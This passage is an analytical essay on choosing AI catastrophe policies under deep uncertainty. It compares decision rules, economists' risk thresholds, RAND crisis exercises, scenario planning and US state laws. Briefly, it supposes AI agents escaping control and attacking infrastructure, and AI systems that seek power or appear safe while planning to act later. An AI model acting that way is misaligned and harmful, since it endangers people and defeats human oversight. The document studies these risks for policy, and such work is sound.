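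*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for adaptive rules. In the model, a regulator limits how far a company may scale up a technology in each period, and adjusts the limit as evidence arrives from using the technology and from the passage of time. Scaling up is irreversible, so holding back preserves the option of stopping later. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that such a limit gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company privately learns, and even if the company cares too little about harm to others. Among policies with this guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon partway through. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reached a similar result for quotas that change with the regulator's beliefs.

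The regulator in this model starts with a single probability that the technology is harmful and sets the limit by maximizing expected value. The guarantee therefore covers uncertainty about what the company knows and wants. It doesn't help a government whose advisers disagree about whether that probability is 2% or 60%.

### What the assumed costs decide

B's advantage over A is fairly secure. With p at 2% or more, B is still better if it costs almost 6 units instead of 1, or if it cuts the risk by just over 5% instead of 30%. B would be worse than A only if the safeguards were almost useless or much more expensive, or if they backfired, for instance by making people overconfident.

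A much lower p would also change the result. If we treat timelines and incentives as certain, Thorstad's credences imply a p of about 0.00015%. At that probability, doing nothing (A) loses less than 0.01 units and B loses about 1. Adding this one extreme estimate to the range therefore makes A the best policy at one end, so E-admissibility and maximality now permit all three policies. The estimate has little effect on the worst-case and regret rules. C's largest regret rises from 24 to 31, but both rules still select C if its effect is certain.

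The superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions gave estimates close to the threshold between A and B. Their medians for the last four premises multiply to 0.29%, just low enough to favor A, but their median overall probability was 1%, which favors B.

The choice between B and C is much more sensitive to the assumed costs. The table varies C's total cost while keeping its effect at a 60% cut and the range of p at 2% to 60%.

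| Total cost of C | E-admissibility keeps | Minimax regret selects | Worst-case rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7 | C | C | C |
| 7 to 94 | B and C | C | C |
| 94 to 181 | B and C | B | C |
| Above 181 | B | B | B |

The break-even points depend on the ratio of the policies' costs to the catastrophe's cost. Someone who gives great weight to future generations might put the cost of a catastrophe at 10,000 units. The break-even point between B and C then falls from 10% to 1%, and C is better across the whole range. If a catastrophe cost only 150 units, the break-even point would rise to 67% and C would never be worth it.

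The case for cheap safeguards doesn't require people to agree on p, as long as they all put it above a fraction of a percent. The case for a slowdown requires some agreement on its cost and effect, and usually on p as well.

### What economists' thresholds imply

Economists have tried to derive such costs from standard assumptions about how much people value consumption and life. They work out the largest one-time risk of extinction that a government acting for everyone should accept in return for the faster growth AI could bring. At that threshold, giving up the growth permanently is as bad as taking the risk, so multiplying the threshold by 1,000 gives the cost of giving it up, in the units used here.

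The table shows thresholds from *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) and *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026). Risk aversion measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Above 1, wellbeing approaches a ceiling, so even infinite consumption would add only a limited amount.

| Risk aversion | Jones: growth rises from 2% to 10% | Jones: death rates also halve | Growiec and Prettner: growth rises from 1.75% to 30% |
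|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | – | – | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | – |

Permanently giving up AI's growth would cost anywhere from 0.01 to 570 in the units used here. A temporary slowdown should cost less, but the choice between B and C is unresolved for any cost from 7 to 181, and these thresholds don't narrow that down.

Longer lives raise the threshold so much because the ceiling on the value of consumption doesn't limit their value. Faster growth matters less when risk aversion is above 1. In Jones's model, even an immediate jump to infinite consumption raises the threshold only from 4.9% to 7.1% when risk aversion is 2.

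Jones also gives a break-even rule for a risk that recurs every year. Using AI is worthwhile as long as the yearly risk, multiplied by the value of a year of life, is below the growth rate. In the United States a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. With 10% growth, AI is therefore worth using at a yearly risk of 1% (6% is below 10%) but not at 2% (12% is above 10%). If risk aversion is 1, the 1% risk justifies using AI for 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction, and the 2% risk justifies no use at all. Jones made up both risk figures to show how sensitive the answer is to the level of risk.

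At a risk aversion of 2, the thresholds in the two studies differ by a factor of more than 4,000. Most of the difference seems to come from the values of life used in the calculations. Growiec and Prettner's thresholds match a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the subsistence minimum, which suggests that they entered a dollar figure. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's study. If Growiec and Prettner had used Jones's value and kept their other inputs, their main threshold would have been about 16% instead of 0.28%.

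Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with risk aversion of 1, society should be willing to give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because consumption in their scenario grows by 30% a year, so the sacrifice would only reduce it to its level about seven years earlier. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That may be true, but willingness to pay measures what removing the risk would be worth, and spending may not remove it.

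*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) accounts for how effectively spending reduces the risk. The baseline is a 1% risk over ten years. Spending could eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. In the draft, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million combinations of inputs, the best level averages 8.1%, but it is zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

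The baseline result doesn't seem to follow from the inputs. Jones values a life at $10 million, so a person would pay about $100,000 in total to remove a 1% risk. Yet spending 15.8% of an $85,000 income for ten years comes to about $134,000 and removes only a third of the risk. This is probably because the model counts ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost. If both calculations use ten years, the best level of baseline spending is zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only if the risk over the decade is above about 2.4%. That threshold falls to about 0.8% if the calculation also includes one future generation as large as the present one, using Jones's assumption that each of its members has twice as much life to lose.

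## How these methods have been used on AI policy so far

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full exploratory modeling study of AI catastrophe. Such a study would test policies in thousands of futures, each with its own pace of AI progress, difficulty of alignment and government response. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance.

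*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes practical risk modeling for AI as fragmented and argues that scenarios can't support real trade-offs unless someone estimates how likely the scenarios are. Planners who use Robust Decision Making (RDM) would reply that this estimate can wait until the end of the analysis.

The closest existing work uses small mathematical models of competition. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan models racing companies and reports results for both a 75% and a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Both figures are assumptions, as in Gan's other papers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that risk disaster whenever their capabilities exceed a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate. It derives limits on the probability of disaster that hold in every equilibrium, meaning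 every pattern of behavior that neither firm could improve on alone. Using these limits doesn't require predicting which equilibrium will occur, but they still depend on the assumed link between capabilities and danger.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines when a country would pause in its own interest. The answer depends partly on whether it fears catastrophe more than losing to a rival. Models like these can show that a policy backfires under particular assumptions, as Gan's did for some slowdowns. None of them tests a list of policies over a broad set of futures and then looks for the conditions that the failures have in common.

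### A simulation that nobody built

Max Reddel's *Rebooting AI Governance* (August 2023) proposes something closer to that. It suggests combining methods for deep uncertainty with agent-based models, which simulate many separate actors and the overall result of their interactions. The actors would include governments, AI companies, civil society groups and ordinary users, each following its own rules.

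A computer would first find futures that turn out badly. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates, would then search for policy packages that do well in those futures. It would keep the packages that no other package beats on one goal without doing worse on another. Finally, the analyst would retest these packages in tens of thousands of futures. Reddel wanted to track several outcomes because a single probability of doom lumps them together.

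A model of this kind could add an account of how people respond as the danger grows, which Carlsmith's argument lacks. But the rules for those responses would mostly be guesses, because nobody has seen governments deal with AI systems that are trying to take power. Reddel warned against standard economic models, which assume perfect foresight and so leave out surprise and panic, but data on how people would panic about AI is no easier to find than data on how governments would respond.

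Reddel described the examples in the proposal as very rough, and they don't seem to have led to a working model. He later led work on deep uncertainty at the Odyssean Institute, then joined the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank whose published work on AI uses written scenarios. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five scenarios: progress stalls, AI automates its own improvement, a few companies dominate, the United States and China race, or countries cooperate. The centre's *AI Preparedness* then recommends 20 policy options for Europe based on how they perform across the five.

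The UK Government Office for Science takes a similar approach in *AI Scenarios 2030*, which combines six major uncertainties into five scenarios for testing policies. Six uncertainties with only two settings each would have 64 combinations, so five scenarios cover less than a tenth of them. Some combinations make little sense, and officials can discuss five stories more easily than thousands of model runs. But a policy that does well in all five scenarios may still fail in a future they leave out.

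### Crisis exercises at RAND

In RAND's "Day After" exercises, different groups work through the same hypothetical crisis involving advanced AI. In each two-hour exercise, 10 to 16 participants act as senior US national security officials. RAND chose this format because it expects the United States to make much of its AI policy in response to crises, and because planning for a crisis can start before it happens.

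*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions with 50 participants in total. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts at RAND or elsewhere. The scenario begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems around the world.

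The participants' choices depended on who they thought was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they wanted to mobilize against further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly do both, so they gave high priority to identifying the attacker. They also looked for "no-regret" responses that would make sense in either case, such as better protecting critical infrastructure, isolating data centers that might be compromised and planning how to disable dangerous robots. Many doubted that the government could shut down selected systems at short notice.

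*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions, with 119 participants, about a scenario in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. Their recommendations depended on whether they thought AI had transformed biological threats or only amplified them, and on whether they preferred to restrict AI models or to focus on the people who might misuse them.

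These exercises provide no evidence about how likely such crises are, because the organizers decide in advance that one occurs. The robot scenario, for example, begins after high-impact failures have happened and leaves open whether they lead to disempowerment. The exercises also can't show that a response would work, because the second half follows a prepared scenario and no model calculates the effects of participants' earlier choices. Calling a response "no-regret" is therefore the participants' judgment, and isolating a data center that turns out to be clean would still cut off a hospital that relies on it.

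Exercises are more useful for finding uncertainties and options that analysts have overlooked, which is part of the first step of RDM. Smith and colleagues may repeat the robot scenario with tools for rapid attribution available from the start. Comparing those sessions with the earlier ones would come closer to testing a policy, but it would show only how the policy affects people's decisions.

### Preparing for crises without ranking them

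AI companies' safety policies mostly concern prevention, such as testing a model before release. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that they neglect how companies and governments would coordinate if prevention failed. Mengesha expects companies to prepare too little, because each would pay for its own preparations while everyone shared the benefits. The paper proposes a public registry of scenarios, in which companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file their plans for each scenario. They might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. Mengesha recommends RDM but doesn't run it, and supports the registry by analogy with nuclear safety, pandemics and cybersecurity.

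In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply some of RDM's principles. They compiled 28 scenarios about loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each group they varied three features, including whether anyone intends the harm, to make the scenarios as different as possible. They wanted to avoid the bias of an older US set of planning scenarios, in which 12 of 15 involved terrorism.

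The team then rated possible government actions in each scenario by their relevance, effectiveness and side effects, whether a government could take them without preparation, and whether anything could replace them. The team listed 65 capabilities but rated only 13, with at most two ratings for each, so the results mainly demonstrate the method.

Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost all of the five decision rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this result holds up, a government could act before it settles its attitude to risk. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the rules overlap. Four of the five count a capability only if it is at least moderately effective, and they differ in what else they require. The fifth counts only capabilities that could change the course of the crisis, and it ranks them differently.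 Under that rule, mobilizing institutions qualifies in 4% of scenarios and containing deployed AI systems in 32%.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, the government needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once and had no substitute for any of them. The response then succeeds only if all 12 work, just as Carlsmith's argument requires every premise to be true. If each capability independently had a 90% chance of working, the chance that all 12 work would be about 28%. Mengesha and colleagues also judged that a government would have to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance.

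They gave the scenarios no weights, but they acknowledge that the choice of scenarios effectively weights them, as it did in the water studies. Their method also doesn't specify when a government should pay for a capability it doesn't need yet, so it lacks the triggers of an adaptive plan.

### Writing the story out

The AI Futures Project tests a proposal by writing a detailed story about it. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges advocates to describe a plausible course of events in which their policy makes the world better. The group regards failure to do so as a warning sign, but doesn't treat success as proof that the policy is good.

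While planning a story in which the United States and China agree to pause, the group realized that a robust agreement would need verification technology that didn't exist, so it added a crash program earlier in the story to develop it. The group also considered liability laws in a scenario where a company suspects that its most powerful system is misaligned, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The group doubts that the prospect of lawsuits would change what the company does next, but accepts that liability could help in other scenarios, such as those about misuse.

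A story follows one path, and its detail can make that path seem more likely than it is. The group acknowledges this and recommends writing several stories. It also asks whether every actor in a story is following its incentives, but one reader objected that some leaders act on ego or whim.

Gan used a model to test part of the group's Plan A, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes as a road map and not a prediction. In Gan's summary, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. The model examines how long such a pause could last. Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so the longer it had lasted, the faster a country that secretly resumed development would catch up. The other country would have less time to respond, and deterring cheating would require more monitoring.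 Eventually the monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth.

In Gan's main example, voluntary cooperation is sustainable for about 19 months. Matching, verified safety research by both sides extends this to more than 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement isn't sustainable even at the start. Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, so the example suggests that the plan may depend on much cheaper monitoring or limits on new chips. It doesn't refute the plan, because Gan assumed the inputs, including computing power that doubles every six months. A fuller study could vary both the cost of monitoring and the limits on new chips.

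### Resilience or earlier limits

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should rely mainly on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they contrast this with nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Nuclear nonproliferation was partly enforceable because bombs require enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones.

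They therefore expect restrictions to gain a few months at most and then become more intrusive, with licenses for new models and limits on what researchers can publish. They point out that the US government once restricted encryption software, which later became the basis of secure online banking and shopping. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* adds that restricting open models would burden some people more than others, which makes the restrictions harder to justify.

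They would prefer to spend money on testing the defenses of hospitals and power grids, rewarding people who report software flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures also help against attackers who don't use AI, so the claim that they are robust is plausible for misuse. The history of cybersecurity gives that claim some support, because attackers could use automated tools for finding software flaws, but defenders adopted them too. That history is much weaker evidence about AI systems that seek power, and better-defended hospitals won't prevent disempowerment if large failures usually lead to it.

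Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* makes a conditional version of this claim, that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several assumptions behind this claim, including that advanced AI will spread slowly. The case against restrictions therefore depends on a contested forecast, as does the case for them.

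Two RAND papers also recommend resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry that countries will race because each expects the winner to gain a lasting advantage. They draw on what stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defenses against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They present this as a way to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it.

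The argument seems stronger for conflict between states than for loss of control. Data centers that can survive a foreign attack might also be harder to shut down if the AI running in them were the problem. In the robot scenario, participants wanted shutdowns to be easier.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects accidents to cancel out some of AI's benefits, so a country that limits the damage could overtake one that developed advanced AI first. Jackson illustrates this with four hypothetical futures between radical abundance and cataclysm, and assumes large benefits in all of them. Extinction is outside that range, so these futures can't show that resilience would prevent it.

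Advocates of precaution argue that if humanity couldn't recover from a catastrophe, governments shouldn't wait for proof before they set limits. In the strictest version, which Bullock (2026) describes but doesn't support, developers couldn't proceed until they had adequately shown that their systems were safe. This reasoning is strongest for open models, because a developer that delays a release can still go ahead later, but nobody can recall the copies once people have downloaded them.

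Irreversibility doesn't always favor restrictions, though. If a halt let a less careful country take the lead, ending the halt might not reverse that. Winter and Bullock add in *Radical Optionality* that strict rules could drive development abroad, and that a government can't determine what to regulate from precaution alone.

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to build the expertise, information and legal powers to regulate later. They claim, without measuring it, that this would place negligible burdens on companies. They also argue that the stakes justify almost anything that improves the odds even slightly. Taken literally, that would also support costly restrictions if they worked. Someone who expects little warning before a catastrophe could agree that governments should build this capacity and still think it far from enough.

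### What each kind of policy depends on

The table compares five kinds of policy as ways of preventing an AI catastrophe. Some have other benefits too.

| Policy | What has to be true for it to help | Cost if that is false | Can a government undo it? | Support so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and published safety frameworks | Smaller failures come first, and someone can act on the reports | Paperwork and false confidence | Yes, easily | Argument and crisis exercises |
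| Independent audits | Auditors can recognize a dangerous system in time | Fees, delays and false confidence | Yes, but not the harm from a wrong audit | Argument |
| Resilience spending | Failures are serious but leave time to recover | Money, though the defenses have other uses | It can stop, but not recover the money | Exercises, past technologies and a small pilot |
| Licensing | Alignment is difficult, regulators can identify dangerous models, and developers can't easily avoid the rules | Delayed products and less competition | Legally yes, but the new powers may last | Mostly argument and historical comparison |
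| A halt to frontier training | The risk is high, rivals comply, and researchers use the time well | Lost benefits, and possibly more risk | Legally yes, but lost time or a lost lead may be permanent | Small models with assumed inputs |

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that use the policies in the first two rows. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and they can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that registration had opened in New York.

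Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* cites all three laws as evidence of a consensus that Congress should adopt nationally. Agreement between legislators and a company they regulate suggests that the burden is tolerable, but it isn't evidence that the laws reduce the risk of catastrophe. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favors public disclosure of how far companies have automated their own research. "Low-regret" reasonably describes a rule that imposes little burden and is easy to repeal, but nobody has calculated its regret in the technical sense.

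The robot scenario is a rough test of the reporting rules. In it, officials take a week to learn that AI agents carried out the attack. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter than that and California's 15-day deadline is longer, although California requires notice within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But these deadlines run from when the developer discovers the incident, so if nobody knows for a week that an AI system is involved, a shorter deadline would help less than faster attribution. Mengesha and colleagues add that reporting rules depend on a government that can investigate, contain and repair the damage, and reports alone can't provide that capacity.

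Definitions are another problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's federal proposal for relying on measurements that don't exist yet. There are no agreed ways to evaluate loss of control, for example, and the proposal leaves "severe risk" undefined. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the United States still has no settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

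Audits also depend on good measurements. Auditors can check whether a company follows its own safety framework without settling any of Carlsmith's premises. But to prevent a catastrophe, they may have to identify systems that seem safe and attractive to deploy but would seek power later. If alignment is difficult, audits are therefore both more necessary and harder. An auditor who wrongly approves such a system could make matters worse by reassuring the people who would otherwise have stopped it.

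Licensing has the same measurement problem, and errors do more harm because a mistaken refusal keeps a safe product off the market. Licensing may also be harder to reverse in practice than in law. Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples are mixed. Courts and officials eventually rolled back the restrictions on encryption, but bombings after the invention of dynamite helped to expand FBI surveillance.

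A halt depends on more assumptions than any of the other policies. Its result depends on the size of the risk, on rivals and on what safety researchers learn in the meantime, as the three-policy model and Gan's scenarios showed for slowdowns. Ending a halt wouldn't restore the conditions that existed before it. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so companies that resume training can advance faster than before.
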